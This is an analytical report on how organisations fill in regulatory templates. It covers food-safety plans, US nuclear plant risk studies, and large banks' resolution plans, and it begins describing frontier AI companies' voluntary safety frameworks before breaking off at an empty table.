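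A template can replace a business's own analysis only if the business works in roughly the way the template assumes. Suppose a restaurant that uses a generic sheet with a limit of 75°C starts cooking meat slowly in a water bath at 60°C. The limit no longer applies, because at lower temperatures safety depends on how long the food stays at that temperature. If the chef crosses out the figure, the plan has no limit at the most important step. The chef has to find a new combination of time and temperature from a reliable source, which is the kind of analysis the template had made unnecessary.

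The size and type of the business also matter. West Northamptonshire Council recommends the pack for small caterers and retailers but considers HACCP more suitable for manufacturers. Tudor's butchery firm supplied meat to dozens of schools, so a single mistake could affect far more people than a mistake at a shop counter. A template chosen by trade alone would not have accounted for that difference.

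A plan can also go out of date even if the kitchen hasn't changed. West Norfolk Council's *Special edition food and safety newsletter* (2026) reported that some businesses were still using the original 2006 edition of the pack, which lacks the material on allergens added later. An owner who regards the plan as the regulator's document may expect the regulator to update it.

Owners who are given only a general instruction to adapt a template have to make the hardest judgement themselves, although they are the least equipped to make it. They can more easily use a list of processes the template does not cover, such as cooking at low temperatures or vacuum-packing, with advice to seek help before starting any of them. Inspectors can use the same list to decide which kitchens with nearly identical plans need a closer look.

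## Plant-by-plant risk studies at American nuclear reactors

In November 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial reactors, asked every licensee to search its own plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, meaning one that badly damages the reactor core. The NRC estimated that each response would take 8,100 hours of work over three years, or about four years of one person's time. It also specified acceptable methods and a standard layout for the reports. The exercise shows how organisations with far more money and specialist staff than a café respond to a demanding template.

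### The request and the reporting format

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Individual Plant Examination for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1988), which engineers usually call Generic Letter 88-20, asked owners to examine every plant for weaknesses. The NRC had already concluded that existing plants posed no undue risk to the public, but it made the request because earlier studies of individual plants had found weaknesses that owners could fix cheaply.

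The long-standing problem of removing heat from reactors after shutdown shows why the NRC preferred individual studies to a uniform rule. The fuel keeps giving off heat, and the NRC had considered whether every plant should have a dedicated system to remove it. It decided that this would cost too much for the benefit and that only an examination of each plant could resolve the problem.

Licensees could choose a probabilistic risk assessment, a method from an industry research programme, or another systematic method that the NRC accepted. They had to answer under oath. The NRC also asked them to use their own engineers as much as possible, so that what they learned would carry over into procedures and training. Critics of British safety cases had complained that staff ignore analyses written by outsiders, and this request addressed the same problem.

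The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out the reporting format in August 1989 in *Individual Plant Examination* (NUREG-1335). The format has a standard table of contents with seven chapters. The two main ones cover how the core could be damaged and how the containment, the building designed to hold in radioactive material, would perform. The Commission's *Initiation of The Individual Plant Examination For Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1989) started the process and gave licensees 60 days to respond.

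The reports would inevitably have a similar structure, but the NRC wanted evidence about the specific plant under each heading. Licensees had to describe how their team had walked through the plant and how they had confirmed that the study matched the plant as built and operated. A plant with several years of experience was expected to use its own failure records for items such as pumps, batteries and diesel generators, or explain why it had not. A licensee could adapt parts of its analysis from a similar "reference" plant, but if it borrowed the table of dependencies between systems, it had to list the differences between the two plants. The NRC asked licensees to show what they had changed, whereas American food regulators tell small meat plants not to use a generic plan "as is".

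### From a broken pipe to a number

A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a plant will have an accident. Analysts draw the possible sequences of events as an event tree, which starts with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. They estimate each system's probability of failure using a fault tree, a second diagram that breaks the failure down into causes, such as a stuck valve or a flat battery.

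Suppose a small pipe breaks once in 100 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Pump A should then replace the lost water, with pump B as backup. Either pump alone can protect the core, and each fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. These figures are invented, but the calculation is standard.

| Path after the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year | Result |
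|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A works | 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.0099 | Core safe |
| Pump A fails, pump B works | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.000099 | Core safe |
| Both pumps fail | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.000001 | Core damage |

At this plant, a pipe break leads to core damage once in a million reactor-years. The last line multiplies the two pumps' failure probabilities, which is valid only if the pumps fail independently.

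Now suppose that one in ten of each pump's failures comes from losing its cooling water, and that at a second plant both pumps take their cooling water from the same supply. Each pump still fails about once in 100 times, but the supply fails once in 1,000 times and stops both pumps together. The pumps' other faults, with a probability of 0.009 each, are still independent. The probability of losing both pumps is therefore about 0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009), or 0.00108, and the frequency of core damage is 0.01 × 0.00108, or about 1 in 93,000 reactor-years. Because the pumps share a water supply, core damage is nearly eleven times as frequent as at the first plant, although each pump is just as reliable.

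An analyst's assumptions can affect the estimated risk as much as the plant's piping does. If the analyst assumes that operators would restore cooling in time nine times out of ten, the contribution from the shared supply falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the estimated frequency of core damage drops to about 1 in 550,000 reactor-years. If the analyst assumes they would succeed 99 times out of 100, the estimate falls slightly below one in a million, and the plant with the shared supply looks as safe as the plant without one.

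The NRC anticipated this problem. Licensees had to report any accident path that contributed at least one core-damage accident per ten million reactor-years, up to a limit of 100 paths. They also had to discuss any path that fell below this threshold only because the analysts had assumed that operators would act successfully and had therefore cut its frequency more than tenfold.

A full Level I assessment adds up the frequencies of the paths to core damage from every initiating event to give the plant's core-damage frequency. Level II covers the containment and any release of radioactive material, and Level III covers the harm to people and the environment. The NRC asked for Level I and an analysis of the containment. It postponed the analysis of earthquakes, tornadoes and other external hazards to a later programme.

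### What the studies found at 108 reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received 75 submissions covering 108 reactor units and published its final review of the studies in 1997 as NUREG-1560. *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*, by Camp, Dingman and colleagues, summarises the findings on core damage and human error.

At some plants the leading cause of core damage was a pipe break, and at others it was a station blackout, in which a plant loses both outside electricity and its emergency generators. Boiling water reactors had lower core-damage frequencies on average than pressurised water reactors, the other main American type, largely because they have more ways of adding water to the core. But the ranges for the two types overlapped considerably.

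The frequencies for most of the boiling water reactors fell within a tenfold range, though one two-unit plant was far below the rest. Pressurised water reactors varied more within each design group than between groups. Westinghouse plants with three cooling loops generally had the highest frequencies and Babcock & Wilcox plants the lowest, but the gap between the two averages was no larger than the spread within either group. The regulator could therefore have learned little about a particular plant from its design alone. This supports the decision to ask for individual studies, if the differences were real.

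Much of the variation between plants came from support systems, which provide electricity, cooling water, ventilation and compressed air. A single support system, such as a shared cooling supply, often serves several safety systems, and the layout of support systems differs greatly even between plants of the same type. Other differences came from the size of a water tank, the life of a battery, or whether operators had to switch the emergency pumps to a new water source by hand.

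Some differences between plants reflected both their design and the analysts' choices. Older boiling water reactors have isolation condensers, which cool the reactor's steam into water and return it to the core. Camp and colleagues thought these more reliable than the equipment that replaced them in later models. But some licensees had generally ignored possible leaks from pump seals. Such leaks would make the condensers useless, so these licensees' plants may have looked safer than they were.

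The studies also led owners to consider changes. Toledo Edison (1993) told the NRC that it had found no severe-accident vulnerabilities at its Davis-Besse plant in Ohio but was considering several improvements identified in the study. The finding of no vulnerabilities was a weak assurance, because the NRC let each licensee set its own criteria for a vulnerability as long as it explained them. The licensee also decided first which weaknesses to correct, although the NRC could require changes if a plant did not meet its regulations.

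### Different numbers for nearly identical plants

David Lochbaum, an engineer at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, used the studies to argue that the NRC relied on them too heavily. *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum, 2000) compared three pairs of plants that should have had similar results.

| Plants | What they share | Difference between the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Callaway and Wolf Creek | Blueprints and materials | A small pipe break was 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway |
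| Indian Point 2 and 3 | Designer and location | Core damage was 27% more frequent at unit 3 |
| Watts Bar and Sequoyah | Designer and owner | Core damage was about nine times as frequent at Watts Bar, and about twice as frequent after a recalculation |

The first pair, Callaway and Wolf Creek, gives the clearest evidence that the analysts' choices affected the results. Both plants have a Room 3101 full of electrical equipment. In the Callaway study, a flood in that room was the most likely cause of core damage. In the Wolf Creek study, such a flood was a tenth as likely to damage the core. The owners may have had different procedures for dealing with a flood, but Lochbaum attributed the discrepancies to different methods and assumptions. He concluded that nobody could use the two studies to tell which plant was safer.

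The Indian Point figures are much less damaging than he suggested. A 27% gap is small when results for similar reactors commonly differ several-fold. The two owners had also divided the work differently between event trees and fault trees, so the closeness of their totals is fairly reassuring. Estimates for individual accidents varied more. One type, in which reactor water escapes through a connected low-pressure system, was 89% more likely in the study for unit 3.

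The Tennessee Valley Authority first calculated that Watts Bar would have one core-damage accident every 3,030 years, and later one every 12,500 years. Lochbaum, who took both figures from a 1994 update of the plant's study, accused the authority of adjusting its results until they met the NRC's safety goal. He did not identify which inputs had changed. The plant was not licensed to operate until 1996, so changes to its design or procedures before it opened may explain part of the improvement.

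Human error is the hardest part of these studies to estimate. Camp and colleagues compared licensees' estimates of the probability that operators would fail to lower the pressure in a boiling water reactor so that low-pressure pumps could add water. Even in the middle of the range, the estimates differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100. There were good reasons for much of this variation. One licensee might have assumed a blackout, while another assumed a slow accident that gave operators up to four hours to act.

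The lowest estimate, from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, resulted directly from the method its owner had used. But some of the plant's low figures also reflect real equipment. Its analysts counted the plant's portable diesel generator, which could recharge the batteries in a blackout, and its procedures for supplying the reactor from the fire-fighting system.

Similar estimates could also be unsound. A licensee that assumed, without checking, that its training, procedures and control room were average would get a result close to other plants' results, but that result would be boilerplate in numerical form. Camp and colleagues warned that "consistency does not necessarily imply validity" and found that many licensees had not done high-quality work on human error.

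### Risks that the studies had in common and left out

Lochbaum's stronger criticism is about assumptions most or all of the studies shared. The analysts assumed that each plant followed its safety rules and had no design errors, and that its reactor vessel would never burst. They also generally assumed that equipment did not become less reliable with age. But owners reported more than 1,000 violations every year, and an NRC office counted 3,540 reported design errors between 1985 and 1994.

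Ashok Thadani, head of research at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), acknowledged the gap at a meeting in 1999. He explained that a design error is not a random event with a probability, since a plant either has one or does not. The explanation is reasonable, but the resulting number is still incomplete. In an earlier study, the NRC had advised caution about core-damage frequencies below 1 in 100,000 reactor-years, because analysts might not have considered every event.

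A common-mode failure is a single fault that disables several pieces of equipment at once, as the shared cooling supply did. Similarly, a shared assumption can introduce the same error into a whole set of risk studies. If every analyst leaves out design errors, every estimate is likely to be too low, and nobody can discover this by comparing plants.

Operating records offer a partial check on plants' failure estimates. Many boiling water reactors have a backup system that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid if the control rods fail to stop the nuclear reaction. Susquehanna's owner estimated that the system would fail once in 16,666 attempts. Lochbaum calculated that, with 35 such reactors each testing the system between once a month and once a quarter, the industry should see one failure every 40 to 119 years. A quick search of NRC files found three reports of the whole system being out of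 action, all dated between December 1996 and August 1998. One came from Susquehanna. At another plant, a broken pipe had disabled the system for at least 13 years.

The comparison is rough, because a pump that an owner reports as inoperable might still work in an emergency, and because the estimate came from an unusually optimistic study. Even so, the gap is far too large for the estimate to be credible.

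Lochbaum also cited a government laboratory's study of 20 recent incidents, in which human performance accounted on average for more than 90% of the incidents' importance to risk. The laboratory put the human share of risk in the plants' own assessments at 5–8%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the study covered only events where something had already gone wrong. The lower figure also does not fit every plant. In the studies that Camp and colleagues reviewed, accident paths that included a failure to lower the pressure made up as much as 44% of a plant's core-damage frequency.

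Some of these faults are reasons for a stricter template. The NRC had no formal standard of its own for these assessments and had not endorsed an industry one. It let licensees define "core damage" themselves, and some used the water level in the reactor while others used the temperature or oxidation of the metal around the fuel. A common definition would have made the results easier to compare without removing any local analysis.

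### Why a common format did not produce common findings

The format required facts that a licensee could get only from its own plant. To tabulate which pumps depend on which cooling supply, for example, an engineer has to trace the pipes and cables or consult accurate drawings. The oil companies' writers, by contrast, could complete a section on uncontrolled wells with a sentence about assembling experts. A risk study also has to calculate a result. If a licensee borrows another plant's study and changes only the name, the calculation still describes the other plant's equipment, and a reviewer who knows reactors has a good chance of noticing.

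According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1996), its staff could not at first conclude that some submissions met the intent of the 1988 letter, and licensees revised them. The staff also asked licensees for more information, which some were slow to provide because their risk analysts were too busy. This review was more thorough than the checks for headings and required elements common in other fields. However, in the later programme on earthquakes, fires and other external hazards, the Commission did not try to validate or verify licensees' results.

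The reviews compared results and methods but not wording, so it is unknown how much text the submissions shared. Different results also do not prove that the analysis was good, because two teams can get different answers about the same equipment by making different assumptions, as the Callaway and Wolf Creek studies suggest. The strongest evidence of site-specific analysis is therefore that the reviewers could often trace a difference in results to a particular pipe, tank or power supply.

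All the licensees had to supply plant data, faced expert reviewers and could pay for the work, so the studies alone cannot show which of these conditions mattered most. The industry's guidelines for managing severe accidents allow a partial comparison, because the same companies adopted them under a looser arrangement.

### Severe-accident guidelines and the 2011 inspections

In its 1988 letter, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not require licensees to write accident-management plans as part of their studies. It was still working out with an industry body what such plans should contain. During the 1990s the owners' groups, associations of companies with the same make of reactor, wrote generic guidelines on what to do once the core has begun to melt. Each plant then had to adapt them to its own equipment. This division of work is sensible because molten fuel behaves much the same way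 in similar reactors, but operators at each plant need to know which valve to open and which pump can reach the core. The industry adopted the guidelines voluntarily.

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in March 2011 prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to check the guidelines at American plants. Its inspectors found that the plants had guidelines in place, but some had not kept them up to date with changes to the site or to the generic version. Plants also differed in how they trained staff and whether they practised using the guidelines in exercises. An NRC task force attributed the uneven results to the scheme being voluntary. NRC staff later evaluated other ways of dealing with voluntary industry initiatives in general.

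These companies had already produced the much more demanding risk studies, so they had the money and expertise to maintain the guidelines. The difference in regulatory pressure is therefore a plausible explanation. The comparison is inexact because a risk study was a single project with a deadline, while guidelines need attention for as long as the plant operates. In addition, the inspectors were checking whether the guidelines were available and ready for use, not how well the original text suited each plant.

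Lochbaum complained in 2000 that few owners had sent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) updated risk studies after changing their plants, so the public could see only the versions from the early 1990s. After Fukushima, one of the recommendations before the NRC was to evaluate the insights from those studies, more than a decade after it had published its review of them.

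## Resolution plans of large banks

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, governments could either let an unprepared company go bankrupt or support it with public money. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tried to create another option. It requires each large banking company to write a resolution plan, usually called a living will, describing how the company could go through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way. Two agencies review the plans: the Federal Reserve, which is the American central bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks.

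If the Federal Reserve and FDIC both find a plan "not credible" or unlikely to produce an orderly bankruptcy, they send the company a list of deficiencies and a deadline. A company that misses the deadline may face stricter capital or liquidity requirements or limits on its growth, according to the agencies' *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)*. After two more years, the agencies can order it to sell parts of its business. Lesser faults, called shortcomings, can wait until the next full plan. The expected penalty for an inadequate plan is therefore large, and a plan that only imitates an adequate one does not reliably avoid the penalty, because the agencies can reject plans for their quality.

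### The template for reduced plans

Smaller and simpler companies may file a "tailored" plan, which focuses on their non-banking business and its links with the bank. In September 2013 the Federal Reserve and FDIC issued an optional template for these plans. According to their *Agencies provide additional guidance for certain resolution plans* (2014), 117 companies with less than $100 billion in non-banking assets had to file their first plans in that round.

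The next year's version, the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *2014 Model Template for §165(d) Tailored Resolution Plan* (2014), is a fill-in form that follows the order of the federal rule.

| Section of the form | Example of what the company must provide |
|---|---|
| Strategic analysis | How long each step would take and what could prevent it |
| Governance | The senior manager responsible for the plan |
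| Organisation | Who holds the collateral the company has pledged, and in which country |
| Information systems | Which units use each key system, and who owns or licenses it |
| Interconnections | The staff, buildings, funding and guarantees that units share |
| Regulators and contacts | Which foreign authority would handle a failed foreign unit |

To answer many of these questions, someone has to find out facts specific to the company, as with the nuclear plants' tables of pumps and cooling supplies. Other questions, such as how the company sets exposure limits or fits resolution planning into its governance, are easier to answer in general terms. A company may answer "not applicable" only if it explains why, and it may attach pages if a blank is too small. It may also refer to the previous year's plan for anything still current. This saves work but gives staff less reason to reread old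 text, and the Gulf oil-spill plans came to list an expert who had died in this way, because old text was not reread.

Under the form, the company also may not count on extraordinary government support to prevent its failure, and it must take into account that it could fail under the Federal Reserve's baseline economic forecast. Using the baseline forecast makes planning easier, because in a normal economy other firms have money to buy the failed company's businesses. If several companies failed in a recession, their plans could all go wrong for lack of buyers. The agencies expected more of the largest banks, whose strategies had to work in a range of market conditions.

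Each plan has a public section and a confidential one. The template lists eleven topics for the public section, including the names of important subsidiaries, the principal officers and the main sources of funding. The company has to describe its strategy there only "at a high level". Outsiders can therefore read only the most standardised part of the plan, and most of the analysis is in the confidential section.

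### Reviews from 2012 to 2016

The largest banks received much closer attention. Eleven of them filed their first plans in July 2012. The agencies responded in April 2013 with common guidance. It changed some of the assumptions and named five obstacles to an orderly bankruptcy, including competing insolvency proceedings in different countries and a shortage of funding. The banks filed again that October.

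On 5 August 2014 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC sent a letter to each bank (*Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers*, 2014). The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2014) called these letters the first company-specific feedback after three rounds of plans. It complained that the earlier lack of feedback had defeated much of the purpose of the process, which was to improve the plans through repeated exchanges.

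According to Mondaq's *Federal agencies release joint statement on second round resolution plans*, the agencies said that the banks' plans shared two failings. The banks had made poorly supported assumptions about how others, including investors, clearing houses and regulators, would behave in a crisis. They had also failed to make, or even identify, the changes in structure and practice that an orderly bankruptcy would need. The Clearing House (2014), a trade body for banks, reported that the regulators' concerns included complicated legal structures and contracts that let trading partners withdraw early. These shared failings could have arisen without copying, because any bank's plan looks more workable if it assumes that everyone else will behave helpfully, and no bank wants to pay for reorganising itself.

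The eight largest American banks filed new plans in July 2015. The Federal Reserve and FDIC published their decisions the following April in *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016). The agencies jointly rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's. Neither rejected Citigroup's, although they found shortcomings in it.

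Both agencies had assigned some teams to each bank and others to a single issue, such as liquidity, across all the banks. A team that reads eight chapters on the same subject can more easily notice copied text or an unusual claim. However, the split verdicts suggest that expert review depends heavily on judgement. Each agency rejected six of the eight plans, and they gave the same verdict on six. If each had chosen its six rejections at random, they would have agreed on five on average (the chance of agreement on any one plan is 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625). Eight plans are too few for a firm conclusion, and the agencies had reconciled their factual findings beforehand. Even so, covering every topic did not guarantee that a bank would pass, and a bank could not know exactly what would be enough.

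Jonathan Gould, who once drafted such plans as a consultant and now supervises national banks as Comptroller of the Currency, argued in *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026) that the agencies had failed more than half of the banks for not meeting expectations they had never publicly stated. He also said that the first banks to file had been told to skip their 2014 plans. That seems to be a mistake, because the Federal Reserve stated in August 2014 that those banks had recently filed them. His complaint about hidden expectations is partly right. The agencies had sent at least one bank, Wells Fargo, a letter setting out their main demands in November 2014, so the bank knew about them even if the public did not. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in April 2016 that the regulators had refined their reviews but could be more open and faster.

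### Wells Fargo's three deficiencies

Wells Fargo planned for the FDIC to take over its main bank, run it temporarily as a "bridge bank", and then split it into regional units for sale. In a letter dated 12 April 2016, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) identified three deficiencies in this plan.

The first was in governance. The financial projections contained errors so serious that the bank had to resubmit them. In the original version, the amount of liquid assets at takeover was inconsistent with the bank having failed. The agencies took this as a sign that senior managers had not checked the plan properly, and asked for proof of a reliable process, including independent checks.

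The second deficiency concerned shared services, the internal support that the bank's essential operations relied on. Wells Fargo had not finished identifying these services, so it could not show that a region would keep working after a sale. The agencies asked for a map linking every critical service to the businesses and regions that used it. They said in advance that a general assurance would not be enough: "stating that all Critical Services are provided in the bank chain does not suffice".

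The third deficiency was in the bank's criteria for simplifying its legal structure. The agencies found them too vague to lead to clear action, and thought that a separate set of "Guiding Principles" could lead the bank to put everyday business ahead of preparing for failure. They demanded clear criteria and, for each region, details of the services, key staff and technology that a buyer would need.

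Wells Fargo had until 1 October 2016 to respond. In December, the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016) reported that the other four banks had corrected their plans but Wells Fargo had not. According to HousingWire, the bank had fixed its governance but not the problems with shared services and legal structure. The agencies barred it from setting up international banking entities or buying non-bank subsidiaries, and gave it until 31 March 2017 to try again. On 24 April 2017, nearly 22 months after the original plan, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2017) announced that the bank had corrected the remaining deficiencies, and they lifted the restrictions.

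In this case, reviewers checked whether the bank's numbers made sense, rejected generic statements, rejected its second attempt and limited its business until it did better. Gulf oil companies faced nothing comparable. Outsiders still cannot easily tell how much the plan improved, because the published letter leaves out the number of regions and the statements that the agencies found too vague. The final decision shows that the agencies were satisfied, but not whether anyone could have sold the regions during a crisis.

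### More specific, or better matched to the guidance?

The agencies issued common guidance for all eight banks' 2017 plans on the day they announced the 2016 verdicts. Gould said that the banks generally conformed to it to make sure they passed. The final version, issued in December 2018, was largely similar, and RegReport's *Fed, FDIC cite living will shortcomings at Barclays, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank* (2018) quoted the agencies as saying that the sections on capital and liquidity remained largely unchanged from 2016. A bank that passed under this guidance may have analysed its own failure more thoroughly, or it may only have learned what the reviewers wanted to read.

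The guidance calls for every bank to estimate the capital and liquidity that its important subsidiaries would need in a failure. The banks therefore calculate the same quantities from different data, much as the nuclear plants did. Gould, whom banks had hired to check some of these models, said the models were driven by assumptions and less rigorous than other financial models. If he is right, a bank can report a specific figure with little sound analysis behind it.

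Recent rounds offer some evidence of matching. In 2024 the agencies asked the eight banks for a system for testing their own preparations, backup strategies for a shortage of capital or liquidity, and more analysis of the foreign approvals they would need. A law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, But Not A Lower Bar*, concluded that the banks had mostly responded "in consistent ways" in their 2025 plans. Besides adding text, the banks had shown in exercises that they could speed up asset sales, delay less important payments and draw on backup funding.

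Gould's criticism is also good evidence that the plans affect how banks operate. He objected that the guidance had caused banks to reorganise their companies and build the capital and liquidity estimates into their internal rules, where they could help to determine when a bank files for bankruptcy. He was complaining that the plans influence daily work too much, which is the opposite of decoupling. The evidence for reorganisation is less clear at individual banks. The agencies praised Wells Fargo for eliminating many legal entities, but they measured the reduction from its purchase of Wachovia in 2008, and a bank would normally remove duplicate companies after a merger anyway.

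Some of the uniformity among the banks' plans is necessary. When a bank fails, its trading partners may rush to cancel their derivatives contracts, which can spread the damage. By 2016 all eight banks had signed the same industry protocol, which temporarily suspends certain rights to cancel. Separate solutions would have worked less well, because both sides of a contract need to accept the same terms.

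No one appears to have published a systematic comparison of the plans' wording. In August 2025, the Federal Reserve and FDIC released the public sections of plans from eight American and 56 foreign banks, enough for a text analysis (*Federal Reserve Board and FDIC release public sections of resolution plans*, 2025). But the public sections cover prescribed topics and leave out most of the detail, so comparing them would probably overstate how similar the full plans are.

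### The clean results of 2026

In May 2026 the agencies reported finding no shortcomings or deficiencies in any of these 64 plans. According to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for certain domestic and foreign banking* (2026), Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup had also corrected weaknesses in their 2023 plans for derivatives. Citigroup had these weaknesses in 2023 even though it was the only one of the eight banks whose plan neither agency had rejected in 2016.

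The agencies may have found no shortcomings this time because the plans had improved or because the reviewers had become more lenient. In every earlier round, they had found a shortcoming in at least one of the largest banks' plans. The law firm noted that the agencies had fewer supervisory staff and other resources than before, and gave the banks much less detailed direction for 2027. It thought they might be moving from comparing banks with one another towards plans tailored to each firm. Gould (2026) called the letters "relatively benign" but abstained from the FDIC's vote on them because he considered the process unlawful and of little value. The ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026) reported that he wanted more time between plans.

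Most of the foreign banks received standard feedback. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Template Letter to 53 Foreign Banking Organizations that Filed Resolution Plans* (2026) has blanks for each bank's name and address. It states that the agencies found no problems in the bank's reduced plan and that the next one is due by July 2028. It does not refer to the contents of any particular plan. A standard letter is a sensible way to tell 53 banks they passed, but it gives them no reason to make their analysis more specific. By contrast, the Federal Reserve's *Agency Feedback Letters for 2026* (2026) lists an individual letter for each of the eight largest American banks.

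Regulators' attention was also unequal in earlier years. Mondaq's *Potential Lessons For Third Wave Resolution Plan Filers* (2017) said that regulators had so far left the smaller filers alone, and that comments on 16 mid-sized companies' 2015 plans had only just appeared. Cleary Gottlieb had earlier described the opposite pattern before August 2014, when some smaller filers got more questions and meetings than the largest banks. Closer scrutiny of the largest banks makes sense, since a small American branch of a foreign bank poses less danger than JPMorgan Chase. But it also means that we can learn little from the eight largest banks about plans that regulators read less closely.

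On 29 September 2026 the agencies published letters on the plans of 15 more companies. Sanneh (2026), in *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*, reported that the agencies had found no formal deficiencies but doubted whether American Express's plan was feasible. They were evidently still judging individual strategies.

### The bank failures of 2023

The failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank in the spring of 2023 are an imperfect test of the living wills described so far, which concern the bankruptcy of a parent company. A separate FDIC rule from 2011 requires large insured banks to plan for their own takeover by the FDIC, and those plans are more relevant here.

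Gould doubted that either Silicon Valley Bank or the FDIC had planned for what happened. On the Friday the FDIC set up a temporary bank for insured depositors, and by Sunday the authorities had invoked an emergency exception to protect uninsured depositors too. He cited the FDIC's inspector general, who found that the agency's readiness to handle large regional bank failures was "not sufficiently mature". The inspector general also found that the bank-level plans needed improvement, partly because the FDIC had suspended the requirement for them from 2018 to 2021 and had too few staff to review them.

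Gould also suggested that planning may have made the FDIC worse at its job. He cited an estimate by the law professor Michael Ohlrogge that the cost of handling failed banks had risen by at least $45 billion over fifteen years. The estimate is weak evidence against the plans because the increase began with the financial crisis, before any bank had filed one.

Credit Suisse failed in the same month as Silicon Valley Bank. The Swiss finance minister said that winding it up according to its plan would have been legally possible but would have caused considerable economic damage. The American agencies had found shortcomings in the bank's plan for its American operations in 2018, but correcting them would hardly have changed the Swiss decision not to use the plan. Even a plan with accurate detail about a particular bank can go unused if the authorities are unwilling to accept the consequences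 of carrying it out. None of the eight largest American banks has failed since they began filing, so their plans remain untested. Gould expects that the failure of one of these banks would "almost certainly not" go according to plan.

The work may still be useful if the authorities choose another route, because a buyer needs to know which systems a business uses and which staff it cannot do without. The FDIC has moved in this direction with its bank-level plans. The ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC updates IDI resolution planning for large banks* (2026) reported that in April 2025 the agency had waived content requiring "speculative analysis", and that it intended to test how quickly banks could fill a virtual data room for potential bidders. Such a test is hard to pass with boilerplate, because bidders need the records of that particular bank, but it does not require the bank to work out what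 could go wrong during a sale.

In June 2026 the FDIC proposed further reducing the requirements for big banks (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*). Gould would like to abolish the bank-level plans and have parent companies file only every five to ten years. Companies would waste less time repeating unchanged information, but they would also get fewer chances to correct their plans. Wells Fargo needed three attempts in less than two years, and specific criticism or a penalty prompted each revision.

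## AI companies' safety frameworks before binding rules

Unlike large American banks, which are required by law to write living wills, the companies that build the most capable AI models began writing safety plans voluntarily. These plans, called frontier AI safety frameworks, are published policies on how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as the risk of a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The EU and California have since set out what these documents should contain. The frameworks that companies wrote before then, with almost no template, are a useful baseline for judging what the rules change.

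### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, having developed it with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models. Later that month METR published a general proposal for such policies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The basic idea was that companies would promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model gained a certain dangerous capability.

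Governments took up the idea of safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework, assess the risks of its models before releasing them, and set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. It also promised to explain what it would do if a model reached a threshold. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model.

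The commitments left each company to choose the risks, the thresholds and the tests. They were a much looser outline than the notice on Gulf oil-spill plans, and there was no penalty for breaking them. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks.

### What a framework contains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a typical structure. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide.

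OpenAI's staff test new models against these thresholds and try to bring out everything a model can do, because a careless test could miss a dangerous ability. If a model reaches a High threshold, the company must sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing the model. At a Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

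METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) divides this outline into nine elements and lists which of the twelve frameworks contain each. All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and nine specify when to run tests. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities during tests.

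The frameworks clearly share much of their structure. Altogether they contain 89 of a possible 108 elements, or 82%, though METR chose the elements for being common, which raises the percentage. This makes the figure not really comparable with the average structural similarity of the Chinese provincial health plans, which was almost the same. The drafters of those plans had a national outline to follow.

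### Scores for twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) examined how much each company commits to in the same twelve frameworks. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each company on 65 criteria, drawn from a scheme that adapts practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means that the framework does not mention the subject, 50% that it gives decent information but leaves important gaps, and 100% that it meets the highest possible standard. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total.

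The table sets these scores beside the number of METR's elements in each framework.

| Company | Common elements (of 9) | Overall score | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
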